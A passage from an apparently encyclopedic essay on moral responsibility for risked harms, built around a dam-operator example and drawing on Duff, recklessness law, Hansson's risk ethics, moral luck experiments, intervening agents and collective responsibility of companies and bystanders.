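Another fix is to compare chances, as in the formal accounts. The driver is then responsible if some alternative was less likely to kill anybody, as staying at home almost always is. The accounts that assign degrees of responsibility also distinguish her from the operator, whose choice raised the chance of disaster by 0.01, about a hundred thousand times as much as her trip to the shops did.

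This is a sensible measure of how dangerous each decision was, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the driver has to answer for the death. If the cyclist's family ask her what happened and why she was on the road, she owes them a full explanation, even if the risk was only one in ten million.

The best reply to the problem of remote chances is that the principle can make people responsible without settling whether they are to blame. The driver can say that she needed food, kept her car in good order and drove carefully, and few people would want a better answer. The operator who wanted to save a day has no answer nearly as good. On this view it is not absurd that a very small chance can make somebody responsible, because the responsibility may be very easy to discharge. The drawback is that the careful driver and the careless operator are now distinguished only by their reasons, not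 by the principle itself.

This reply does not cover people who deny that they have anything to explain. In one of Duff's examples, an examiner fails a bad thesis, knowing that the student's career depends on the result. If the career ends, the examiner is responsible under the principle, because passing the thesis would not have ended the career. One could say that academic standards justified the decision, but the examiner may make the stronger claim that an examiner's job is to judge the thesis, and that the effect on the student's career is not even a weak reason to pass it.

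Duff presents this as a real moral disagreement. If the examiner is right, the responsibility principle is false as stated, even in the weak sense of "responsible". Its defenders would have to limit it to outcomes that give the agent some reason against the act. The limited principle would still apply to the dam operator, since keeping water out of the village is part of her job.

### Recklessness in law

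Criminal lawyers distinguish between intending a harm and risking it. Duff's test for intention is whether the action would have failed if the harm had not happened. Barrett bombed a prison wall to help his friends escape, and the explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby. His plan could have succeeded without any deaths, so by this test he did not intend them. If he was certain that people would die, Duff would still say that he killed them intentionally, because he was fully answerable for their deaths. If he thought deaths were possible but did not expect them, he was at most reckless. Duff leaves open what to say if Barrett thought deaths were likely but not certain.

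The operator did not expect a flood, so she was at most reckless. But if she had chosen the quick method because she hoped it would drown a rival in the village, she would have intended his death, even though the chance was only 1%. Duff's test for intention does not depend on the size of the chance. This is another reason to distrust thresholds, because with a high enough threshold the principle would not cover somebody who was trying to kill.

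Unlike the responsibility principle, legal definitions of recklessness consider whether the risk was justified. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a set of model rules for American states, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. The Illinois statute *720 ILCS 5/4-6* uses nearly the same words. Neither text gives a figure for "substantial".

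A person can also be more or less aware of a risk. Suppose a man fires a gun that he reasonably believes to be empty. *Beyond Belief*, an article on American criminal law, criticises courts that ask only whether such a belief was reasonable. It argues that the strength of his belief is what matters. A man who is 95% sure that the gun is empty may have good grounds for his belief, but he is also aware of a 5% chance that it is loaded.

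The English test for recklessness comes from *R v G & R* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, assuming that the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions. It held that, for criminal damage, a person is reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances known to him. The decision overruled *Caldwell*, under which a person could be reckless about an obvious risk that had never crossed his mind.

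The English test does not include the word "substantial". Duff, writing before *R v G*, discusses a draft criminal code with almost the same wording. He points out that taking even a small risk of minor injury might be reckless if the act does not do enough good, while a surgeon can reasonably perform a very dangerous operation if it gives the patient the best chance of survival. On this reading, the size of the chance must be weighed together with the seriousness of the harm and the value of what the person is trying to do. No single figure is then needed, but people who disagree about values may also disagree about who is reckless.

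The person who takes the risk does not decide whether it was reasonable. If the operator sincerely thinks that saving a day justifies a 1% chance of flooding a village, she still knows about the risk, and a jury can find that taking it was unreasonable. Rosen's argument might excuse her from moral blame, but it would not help her under either legal test.

The operator who wants to save a day is therefore likely to count as reckless, while the careful driver is not. An operator who clears the channel quickly because a hospital is running out of water probably isn't reckless either. Under the responsibility principle, all three are responsible if the harm occurs.

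Another of Duff's examples shows why it can make sense to separate these questions. A man rushes to stop a friend's daughter from falling downstairs and drops the friend's valuable vase, knowing that it will probably break. He is not reckless, because he was right to save the child. But the friend can still ask him to explain why he broke the vase, and saving the child is an excellent reason.

Neither legal test requires that a safe alternative existed, so the operator could be reckless even if the slow method carried some risk. But an easy and certainly safe alternative is strong evidence that a risk was unreasonable, because she would have little justification for taking that risk.

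### When the delay costs lives

Suppose 200 people live in the village and a flood would drown them all. Quick clearing has a 1% chance of causing the flood. Slow clearing is certain not to cause it but takes a day longer, and during that day a hospital will run out of water and three patients will die.

One approach is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and compare the totals. Hansson describes this as the standard method in professional risk analysis. The expected number of deaths is two (0.01 × 200) if the operator clears the channel quickly and three if she clears it slowly, so by this method she should clear it quickly. If the delay would kill only one patient, she should clear it slowly.

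Judging a choice by its actual outcome doesn't help the person who has to make it. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, describes an engineer who does not reinforce a bridge, although it has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. If the bridge holds, anyone who judges only by results must say the engineer acted rightly, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would hold.

A comparison of expected deaths leaves out who runs the risk and who gains from it. Hansson (2018) begins *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* by identifying the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit and the people who decide. One person can have more than one of these roles. At the dam, the operator decides, the villagers are exposed and the patients benefit, so it matters whether the patients are also villagers.

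In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) starts from the premise that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, one that holds unless something overrides it. Enforcing this right strictly would stop all traffic. Hansson therefore proposes a fair exchange of risks, which would allow the woman to drive to the shops. Other people may expose me to the risks of their driving if I may expose them to the risks of mine, provided that the whole arrangement is fair and works to my advantage.

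For the operator, the answer depends on where the patients come from. Suppose all three will come from the village, but nobody knows yet who will fall ill. Each villager then has a 1% chance of drowning if the operator works quickly and a 1.5% chance of being one of the three patients if she works slowly, so the quick method is safer for every villager. Now suppose the patients all live in a distant city that runs no risks for the village. The expected deaths are still two with the quick method and three with the slow one, but the quick method now exposes each villager to a 1% chance of drowning with no benefit to them.

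Fair exchange seems to rule out the quick method in the second case, even though it would probably save three lives, and some people will find this too strict. A defender of fair exchange could reply that the villagers benefit in other ways from living in a country where communities take risks for each other, but then the verdict depends on how much of life in that country one counts as part of the exchange.

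Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to solve the problem with two rights. People have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and a limited right to do things that put others at risk. On this view, people may generally impose some risks, because a ban would restrict freedom too much. Other risks need a special reason, because general permission would threaten people's well-being too much. Driving to the shops seems to be the first kind, but a 1% chance of drowning a village surely belongs to the second, so the operator needs a sufficient reason.

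Saving three lives is a strong candidate for a reason that excuses the risk, but Steigleder also holds that nobody may sacrifice one person for any number of others. If quick clearing counts as sacrificing the villagers, the hospital's need cannot justify it. The operator can say that it doesn't count as sacrificing them, because she isn't using them as a means of getting water to the hospital and expects them all to survive. Steigleder quotes a narrower absolute right from Alan Gewirth, the right of innocent people not to become "the intended victims of a homicidal project". The operator respects that right, since on Duff's test she does not intend any deaths. If the flood would only ruin the villagers' fields, her case is easier, because Steigleder allows people to damage property when necessary to save a life.

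Philosophers also disagree about whether the villagers are harmed if no flood comes. Steigleder reports Stephen Perry's argument that risks are not harms. If a quarter of the workers who breathe a toxin fall ill, this may be because only their bodies react to it. Nothing happens to the others, and the 25% figure only reflects that no one knows which workers will react. Similarly, if the bank of the channel is sound, quick clearing was never going to flood the village. Claire Finkelstein holds that being put at risk is itself a harm. On Perry's view, putting people at risk can still infringe their rights. So on either view the villagers may have a complaint even if they stay dry, but the responsibility principle does not cover it.

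The operator can defend her choice much better after a flood if every villager agreed to the quick method. But if she needs everyone's agreement, one villager who refuses can condemn three patients, and she may not have time to ask 200 people. Drivers could never get the agreement of everybody they might hit. The operator could instead consider what reasonable villagers would accept. That avoids the practical problem, but nobody has actually consented, and to work out what reasonable villagers would accept, she first has to know whether the risk is fair to them. This brings back the questions about benefit and exchange.

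Even if the operator chooses correctly, she may have something to answer for. If she works quickly and the village floods, she is responsible for the flood. If she works slowly, she knows that the patients will die and that the quick method would get the water to them. She might say that she merely failed to save them, and Duff notes that English law makes people liable for such a failure only if they had a special duty of care. But a person in charge of a hospital's water may well have one. If she does, she is responsible for the patients' deaths when she works slowly, because the quick method was a safe alternative for them.

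The principle is therefore a poor guide to which method she should choose. Suppose the delay would kill only one patient. Slow clearing would certainly make the operator responsible for a death, while quick clearing would give her a 99% chance of being responsible for none. If she cared only about not being responsible for any deaths, she would choose the quick method, even though it would cause two expected deaths instead of one.

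## Does it matter if luck or another agent's act completes the harm?

Ruth and Clara run identical dams in neighbouring valleys. Each finds her channel blocked and clears it quickly to save a day, though she knows this has a 1% chance of causing a flood and clearing it slowly has none. Clara's bank holds, but Ruth's is the one in a hundred with a hidden weakness, and her village floods. Under the responsibility principle, Ruth is responsible for a flood and Clara is not, although they knew the same things and made the same choice.

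Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this kind of case famous in two 1970s articles, both called "Moral Luck". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes the problem as a conflict between the Control Principle and everyday judgements. Under this principle, we may judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control, so two people who differ only in ways neither controlled deserve the same judgement. But most of us seem to blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose bullet misses because the victim trips.

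Nagel calls this resultant luck, meaning luck in how things turn out. He thinks luck also affects people's circumstances, their characters and the earlier causes of their choices. Ruth faced her decision only because debris happened to block her channel, and she may have been born impatient. Someone who excuses her for the flood because she did not control the bank therefore has to explain why the same reasoning does not also excuse her choice. Nagel thinks that if we applied the Control Principle consistently, we could not judge anyone for anything.

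### Is Ruth more to blame than Clara?

Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. Ruth is responsible for more than Clara because she is also responsible for a flood, but both are responsible to the same degree, and the Control Principle applies only to degree. The responsibility principle fits this distinction because it determines what an agent has to answer for, not how much blame she deserves. People who think that luck never makes anyone more blameworthy can therefore still accept the principle.

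Zimmerman extends the idea to luck in circumstances. Suppose a third operator's channel never blocks, but she would freely have chosen the quick method if it had. On Zimmerman's view she is as blameworthy as Ruth, even though there is nothing in particular she is to blame for. Hanna objects, using the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny. Jenny would have collaborated in conditions like those of Nazi Germany, but Hanna finds her less culpable than someone who did. Anyone who agrees with Hanna about Jenny and with Zimmerman about Ruth and Clara needs a reason to treat luck in circumstances differently from luck in results.

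Talbert also argues that blame doesn't depend on outcomes. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim. In one version of the case either bullet alone would have killed him, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation differ on which version has each assassin contributing more to the death. Talbert accepts that we may need such a theory to work out what the assassins are responsible for, but argues that it would be strange to blame them more or less after reading a persuasive book about causation. Talbert concludes that if the size of their contribution doesn't affect their blame, the outcome doesn't either.

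Even if Ruth and Clara are equally to blame, Ruth's bad luck means that she has to face the villagers and help them rebuild, while Clara goes home. Williams thought that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own should feel what he called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel and which may include wanting to compensate the family. Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take more responsibility for the consequences of one's actions than justice requires. If a hundred operators each take a 1% risk, they could share the cost of a flood more fairly by each paying a hundredth of it into a fund. Ruth would still have to explain to her villagers why their houses flooded, because no other operator could do that for her.

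Moore thinks that outcomes affect how blameworthy a person is. People resent those who succeed in doing harm more than those who fail, and they feel guiltier when they have caused harm themselves. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm are more blameworthy. Sverdlik raises the difficulty of saying exactly how results change a person's moral standing. If Ruth is more to blame because people drowned, her blame might also depend on how many villagers were away that weekend. Agent-regret could also explain at least some of the extra guilt, even if people who cause harm are no more to blame.

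Other philosophers, including Richards, think that outcomes matter only as evidence of what somebody intended or how careful she was, which we seldom know exactly. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that an operator worked with ordinary care, at a 1% risk, or sloppily, at a 10% risk. If the village floods, he should now think it about 91% likely that she was sloppy (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01)). If it stays dry, the figure falls only from 50% to about 48%. He can therefore reasonably think worse of Ruth than of Clara. But if he already knows that both of them took a 1% risk, he learns nothing more about either from the flood.

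### Experiments on outcomes and blame

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested how much outcomes influence people's judgements by asking volunteers on a website to judge short stories. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions varied in whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought she would, and whether she did. For each type of judgement, 160 people gave ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

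| Factor | Wrongness | Permissibility | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent believed | 62% | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| What the agent wanted | 21% | 21% | 13% | 30% |
| What happened | 3% | 3% | 22% | 20% |

Outcomes hardly affected judgements of wrongness but substantially affected blame and punishment. Beliefs mattered more than desires for all four judgements, which fits a principle based on what the agent knew rather than what she was trying to do. But Jenny either thought she would burn the hand or did not think so, and people might make different judgements about someone who knowingly takes a 1% chance.

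Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, had some participants directly compare two agents who differed only in luck, which Cushman's volunteers did not do. In the stories, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while answering the phone. Only Anna's son drowns. Among 196 people who read just one of the stories, those who read about Anna judged the mother more harshly. Of another 95 people who read both stories and rated both mothers, 89% rated the two actions equally wrong and 87% blamed the mothers equally, but only 64% gave them the same punishment.

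In a further study, 89 people said how far they agreed that Anna and Beth should be judged alike. For blame, 87% agreed at least to some extent, though only 60% agreed completely. For punishment, only about half agreed. *They should have known better* reports a similar difference between blame and punishment in two studies of judgements about a driver. The outcome slightly affected blame, but most participants chose heavy punishment if, and only if, the driver was negligent and the result was bad.

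People who see only one story may be making an inference like the inspector's. Kneer and Machery asked 566 people about either Anna or Beth. Those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for the others. They were also more inclined to say that the mother should have realised the risk was high, but they did not think that Anna had actually known more than Beth.

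Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, argue that this is a mistake. One of their stories resembles the dam example. Ms Russel owns a strawberry farm near a river and spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers, because she believes there will be no flood that year. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

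Among 169 people who each read one ending, those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely and blamed Ms Russel more, by 0.70 standard deviations. Among 84 people who compared two farmers with different endings, the difference in blame fell to 0.49, and the difference in punishment fell from 1.18 to 0.63. About four in five of those 84 people put the two farmers' chances of a flood within five percentage points of each other. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people do not really think the outcome should change their estimate of the risk, and that the outcome distorts their judgement when they have nothing to compare it with.

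In another experiment, 175 people estimated the risk before learning how the story ended, but this did not significantly reduce the effect. Having an expert state the probability reduced it most. In Ruth's case, everybody already knows that the risk was 1%, so most of the distortion should disappear, although a direct effect on punishment may remain.

These results suggest that most people, on reflection, blame lucky and unlucky agents equally. If so, the conflict Nagel described between people's judgements and the Control Principle is smaller than philosophers assumed. Moore's argument also loses support, because hindsight may explain some of the resentment he describes. But a majority can be wrong about ethics, and the minority who blamed Anna more may have seen something the others missed. A belief that began as a bias may still be true. Kneer and his colleagues also recruited their participants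 online in the United States, so people elsewhere may judge differently.

The experiments are even less informative about the responsibility principle, because they did not measure who participants thought had to answer for the outcome. Someone could blame Anna and Beth equally and still think that only Anna has to answer for a death.

### When somebody else breaks the bank

When a separate cause such as a cloudburst produces the outcome, people may become too lenient about what the agent did. In another of Cushman's stories, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. Acting as jurors, 19.5% of people gave the runner no prison time. In a second version, the rival dies because the salad already contained hazelnuts, to which he really is allergic. This time 34.5% gave the runner no prison time, though the runner had done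 the same thing. Each group had 200 people, and in a smaller repetition the figures were 16% and 45%.

Cushman's explanation is that people look for the cause of a death and, if the runner didn't cause it, some never consider what he intended. But a death he didn't cause doesn't seem to make his attempt any better. So when one person makes a harm possible and another carries it out, we should be careful not to forget the first person once we have found the second.

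Suppose Ruth's bank has no hidden weakness, but the quick way of clearing removes its stone facing for a night. The bare bank will hold unless somebody digs through it. A farmer with a grudge has threatened to do that, and Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance he will. The slow way would leave the facing in place and keep him out. She chooses the quick way, and that night the farmer digs through the bank and floods the village.

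In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain of causes leading to a harm. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he has caused the forest fire. If the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it instead.

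On this view, the farmer caused the flood and Ruth only gave him the opportunity. Hart and Honoré accept that a person can be liable for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm, especially if she had a duty to guard against his act, but they distinguish this from causing the harm. Ruth would then not meet the last condition of the responsibility principle, because her clearing did not bring about the flood. According to Sartorio, responsibility can pass only through causation. If the farmer's act breaks the causal chain, Ruth's responsibility for her choice cannot pass to the flood.

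This view respects the farmer's own decision, but the 1% risk that Ruth knew about was just the chance that he would dig. If his digging excused her, she could never be responsible for the flood she risked, because the only event that could trigger it would also excuse her. On the NESS test, stripping the bank was a cause of the flood, since the bare bank and the digging were together enough for a flood and the digging alone was not. Holding Ruth responsible does not excuse the farmer, just as one sniper's shot does not excuse the other's.

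The law of compensation often takes the same approach. Under the American *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), if someone's conduct is negligent because another person is likely to act in a certain way, that act does not free her from liability, even if it is a crime. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left his client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and the court held him liable for what a thief took. English criminal law limits such liability more. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter, because the other man had made a free and informed choice. Unlike Ruth's villagers, however, the man who died had chosen the risk for himself.

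If another person's foreseen act never breaks the causal chain, people become responsible for too much. In Williams's 1973 example, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, will shoot one. Suppose Jim refuses, and the captain's subordinate, Pedro, shoots all twenty. Jim knew this would happen and knew how to save nineteen of them, so on this view he is responsible for nineteen deaths. Anyone willing to make a threat could then make other people responsible for his own murders. Williams denied that Jim would be bringing about the deaths through Pedro.

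Ruth differs from Jim because she added to the danger. Pedro was already about to shoot the prisoners when Jim arrived, but the farmer could not have got through the bank if Ruth had left it alone. So a foreseen act by someone else should not excuse an agent who made that act possible or more likely. Under this rule, Jim is not responsible but Ruth is, and so would be someone who built an AI system foreseeing the harm it might choose to do.

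The rule would also cover a shopkeeper who sold the farmer his spade after hearing the threat. That seems right if she believed him. But if she knew only that a customer might someday misuse a spade, the problem of remote chances comes up again.

### A route nobody foresaw

A flood can also happen in a way the operator never considered. Suppose Ruth knows that one bank in a hundred has a hidden weakness. Her bank is sound, but quick clearing sends branches downstream, where they jam under a bridge and force the river into the village. Slow clearing would have lifted the branches out. Ruth had a different danger in mind, but she believed that quick clearing might flood the village, and it did, so she meets every condition of the responsibility principle as stated.

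In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a child might be burned by a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

Suppose quick clearing uses a dredger and slow clearing uses only shovels. A meteorite hits the dredger and drives it through the sluice gate, and the village floods. With the slow method, the meteorite would have landed in mud. The quick clearing is again a NESS cause of the flood, so Ruth seems to meet every condition. Yet few people would hold her responsible. Hart and Honoré thought coincidences can break a causal chain just as free acts can. In one of their examples, a man knocks another to the ground, where a falling tree happens to kill him. In their view, the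 attacker caused the bruises but not the death.

Moore's account of luck leads to the same conclusion. He thinks that when people say morality should be immune to luck, they usually mean events that are far from normal, not everything outside a person's control. We do not call a gunman lucky for hitting his target in still air, even though he did not control the weather, but we would call it luck if a hurricane blew his bullet off course.

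One could therefore add to the responsibility principle that the outcome must result from the kind of danger the agent knew about. This excludes the meteorite, but whether it excludes the jammed bridge depends on how the danger is described. The bridge is excluded if the danger is "a weak bank gives way", but not if it is "clearing the channel in a hurry sends water where it should not go". A rough test is whether learning beforehand that the harm could come about this way would have given Ruth a noticeably stronger reason to choose the slow method. A warning about the bridge would have, while a reminder that meteorites sometimes fall would not. Nagel could reply that Ruth had no more control over the weak bank than over the meteorite, but she knew about weak banks when she decided that saving a day was worth the risk.

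## When can a group know a risk and have a safe alternative?

Companies and public authorities operate dams more often than individuals do. Suppose the three directors of a water company vote to save a day by clearing a channel quickly, and the village floods. To apply the responsibility principle to the company, we have to know whether it is an agent, what it means for a company to know about a 1% risk, and which alternatives it had. These questions are even harder for an unorganised group, such as strangers watching from the river bank.

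### Companies as agents

The philosopher Peter French distinguishes two kinds of group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005). An aggregate is merely a collection of people, while a conglomerate is an organisation whose identity is more than the identities of its members. The water company would still be the same company if all three directors retired. French thinks conglomerates can be responsible because they have ways of choosing a course of action on rational grounds, hold their members to stricter standards of conduct than the wider community does, and have defined roles that give certain people certain powers.

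Christian List and Philip Pettit start from what any agent needs, whether it is a person, an animal or a company. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) explains that an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on its goals in light of its beliefs. Even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting these conditions. To be responsible, an agent must also be able to judge what is right or wrong and be guided by that judgement, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and be free to choose. List thinks a company with suitable procedures can do all of this. For example, the water company might have a safety committee that can stop any plan it finds unacceptable.

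Sceptics such as Anthony Quinton hold that talk of what a group believes is only an indirect way of talking about what its members believe. List replies that social scientists need to treat firms and states as agents to explain what they do, and that this is a good but not conclusive reason to think they really are agents. Matthew Baddorf objects that having a mind requires consciousness, which companies lack. List agrees that companies are not conscious but does not make consciousness a condition of responsibility. Baddorf's objection is also weaker against the responsibility principle than against corporate blame, because a company can explain its decision to the villagers, pay for repairs and change its procedures even if it cannot feel guilty.

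The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents control as a more serious problem. List and Pettit argue that control is no more mysterious in a group than in a person, but their argument does not explain what a group's control consists in. Kendy Hess and Kenneth Silver try to explain it by arguing that a group can respond to reasons of its own.

Control matters here because the slow method counts as a safe alternative only if it was available to the company. List describes a corporation that makes a risky decision after its board considers and dismisses a safer course, which he says may have been entirely open to it. Even if the slow method was never going to win the vote, that shows only that the company was unwilling to use it. An impatient operator is able to wait a day even if she hates waiting, and the company could have cleared the channel slowly if its directors had voted to. It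 would have been unable to do so if its crews had refused the work and it could not hire anyone else. The lack of votes does limit what a single director could have achieved, which affects what each member is responsible for.

### When no director agrees with the company

A group's judgement can differ from that of every member. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells Pettit's imagined case of three employees deciding whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Each will vote for it only if she thinks the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. A majority accepts each of these claims, yet all three vote against the measure.

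The same thing could happen at the water company. Suppose its directors disagree as follows:

| | Might quick clearing flood the village? | Is slow clearing certain not to? | Can the company clear slowly? | So is there a risk the company can avoid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

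The fourth answer should be yes if and only if the first three are. Each director is consistent, but the majority's four answers contradict each other, so the company needs a rule for settling its view. It could vote on the fourth question alone, which gives a unanimous no. Or it could use what List calls the premise-based procedure, voting on the first three questions and working out the fourth answer from the results. This gives a yes, although no director believes that answer.

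Suppose the majority is right about the first three questions, so each director is wrong about exactly one of them. All three would still choose the quick method. Director 1 thinks there is no other way to do the job, Director 2 thinks the slow method is risky too, and Director 3 thinks the quick method is harmless. None of them knows both that the quick method is risky and that a safe alternative is available, so the principle does not apply to any of them. But if the company has adopted the premise-based answers, it knows both, and the principle applies to the company alone. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit makes the general point that members may have excuses that the corporate body lacks.

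This is a problem for Quinton's view, because the company's belief could not stand for the belief of any member. List reports that, in general, no democratically organised group can always follow the majority on every issue and also hold consistent views on several logically connected ones. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that the dilemma will arise for any group that avows purposes, and that such a group has to make its views consistent at the group level, not the individual level.

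It seems odd, though, that the company's responsibility should depend on its voting rule. If the directors vote only on the last question, the company's official view is that it has no safe alternative, even though no director has changed his mind. A company could choose this rule to have an excuse. But its directors had all the relevant facts between them, and the company could have learned those facts by asking three questions instead of one. Like the operator who threw away the safety manual, it may still be responsible because its ignorance was its own fault.

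### What a company knows

People can mean at least three things when they say that a company knew about a risk:

- Each of its members knew.
- Its procedures had registered the risk, so that the risk was part of what the company took into account when it decided.
- The risk was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew about it, everyone knew that everyone knew, and so on.

Suppose every employee has noticed a crack in the bank, but each assumes that somebody else has reported it. The company has not registered the crack through its procedures, even though every employee knows about it. If an inspector reports the crack to the directors and they discuss it before they vote, the company has registered the risk, even if the accountants have never heard of it. If the inspector instead announces the crack at a meeting of the whole staff, it becomes common knowledge.

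For a group agent, the responsibility principle requires the second kind of knowledge. An agent's knowledge counts against it because the agent could have used that knowledge in choosing, and a company chooses through its procedures. If every member had to know, a large company could almost never know anything. Common knowledge is even more demanding. Michael Bratman makes it a condition for people to share an intention, but a company can act without it. For example, a crew can clear a channel on the directors' orders without knowing why the directors chose the quick method.

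The company has to register both the risk and the safe alternative, and connect them. If one department has a file on weak banks and another has one on slow clearing, but nobody who decides how to clear the channel sees both, the company doesn't know that it could avoid the risk.

This standard gives companies an incentive to keep bad news out of their procedures, for example by telling engineers never to write down a probability. Such a company would also be at fault for its own ignorance. To keep companies from doing this, List suggests that the law could refuse an operating licence to any powerful organisation that cannot show its procedures make it fit to be held responsible.

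### Groups with no procedures

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that bystanders can be responsible as a group even though they have no shared procedures for recognising a risk. In her examples, strangers watch someone being beaten or killed, and they could stop the attack only by organising themselves. Held thinks such a "random collection" of people can be responsible for failing to form an organised group. Larry May and Torbjörn Tännsjö also hold that a set of people can be at fault without a shared way of making decisions.

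The obvious objection is that a set of people is not an agent, so it has no options and cannot fail to take a safe one. List gives the example of pedestrians whose movements happen to cause a stampede. The pedestrians made no decision as a group, so they have none to explain. The objection applies even to the weak sense of responsibility, which requires somebody who can answer for the outcome.

Tännsjö replies that any set of people can count as an agent whose beliefs and desires are simply a list of its members' beliefs and desires. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, objects that such a list cannot explain what a group does. The three directors' beliefs, for example, are the same under both voting rules, but the company's view depends on the rule. Adding the directors' opinions about which rule to use to the list would not help, since we would then need another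 rule for combining those opinions.

Tännsjö also compares collective responsibility to strict liability, under which people are legally answerable for damage they caused even if they were not at fault. Petersson points out that strict liability is mainly a way to compensate victims and prevent harm. Because it doesn't depend on fault, it cannot show that blaming a group is fair.

Another difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. Petersson imagines a man trapped under a girder that any two people could lift. If nobody lifts it, every pair of people in the world has failed to, and it would be absurd to blame them all. He therefore proposes that people can be responsible as a group only if they think of the group as a single unit that can act, and this explains their behaviour. They must have thought about what "we" could do, but they do not need a decision procedure.

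He tests this on three versions of the case, in which you and I are the only people who know about the accident:

- We have no way of communicating. Neither of us is to blame, together or separately.
- One or both of us refuse to think about what we could do together. Whoever refuses is individually responsible for the consequences.
- We agree to lift together but argue about whether to pull on "three" or on "ten", and the man dies while we argue. The two of us may be responsible as a group.

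Held's bystanders may be most like the pair in the last version. Stanley Bates replied to her that the bystanders are not really a random collection, because they face the same problem and can talk to each other.

### Three boats on a lake

Björnsson (2010), in *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control*, describes a case in which people seem to share responsibility without knowing about each other. Alice, Bill and Cecil each paint a boat and pour the leftover solvent into the same lake. Each knows that solvent could harm wildlife but decides that safe disposal would be a hassle. One person's solvent would have done no serious damage, but the solvent from any two is enough to kill all the fish, and the fish die.

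None of the three could have saved the fish alone, because the other two would still have killed them. Yet Björnsson reports that almost everyone he has asked thinks all three are responsible for the death of the fish, not just for polluting the lake. He contrasts them with Adam, who pours the same solvent into a lake where a natural process is already producing enough poison to kill the fish. Most people are reluctant to hold Adam responsible for those deaths, though he did what Alice did and for the same reason.

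The responsibility principle does not cover Alice. She wrongly thought that disposing of her solvent safely would keep the fish out of danger, just as Sam wrongly thought that the mayor would live if he didn't shoot. The three together did have a safe alternative, but they were not an agent and did not know about each other. The NESS test doesn't distinguish Alice from Adam, because Alice's solvent and Bill's were together enough to kill the fish, and so were Adam's solvent and part of the natural poison.

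Björnsson's explanation depends on how people explain events. When lightning burns down a house, we mention the lightning but not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. He thinks that people hold someone responsible for a bad outcome when three things are true:

1. Motives like hers, such as not caring enough about the environment, commonly explain outcomes like this one.
2. Such motives tend to change when people are held responsible.
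3. Her own motives are part of a significant explanation of what happened.

"The fish died because Alice, Bill and Cecil didn't care about the lake" is a better explanation than one that mentions only Alice, since the fish would have died anyway and Bill and Cecil did just as much as she did. So Alice is responsible, but only jointly with the others. In Adam's case, the natural explanation is that the lake was poisoned, and mentioning his attitude adds little.

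The account also covers people who do nothing. Three walkers in a wood, each believing they are alone there, ignore cries for help from a woman clinging to a ledge inside a well. Any two of them could have pulled her out, but she falls to her death. Björnsson holds all three responsible for the fact that nobody saved her. If only one walker had been there, that walker would not be responsible for this, because one person could not have saved her.

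Björnsson defends treating Alice and Adam differently, which may seem arbitrary, by arguing that responsibility for outcomes always depends partly on luck. He says this is also why Ruth has to answer for a flood and Clara does not. A bigger problem is that whether an explanation is good depends on what we expect of people. Someone who thinks boat owners owe nothing to fish would explain the deaths by the chemistry of the solvent. Björnsson accepts this and concludes that we must decide how much people ought to care before we can say who is responsible.

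In *All Together Alone*, Broadhead (2014) sets a stricter standard for genocide and other wrongs that people commit in concert. A person is responsible for a collective wrong as such only if she intentionally took part in it as a member of the group. By this standard, Alice would be responsible for pouring away her own solvent but not for what the three did together. Petersson's requirement would also rule out holding the three responsible as a group, since none of them thought about what they could do together. These views keep people from being responsible for the acts of strangers, but they also imply that three careless people could kill every fish in a lake without anyone being responsible for the deaths.

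### What they could have done together

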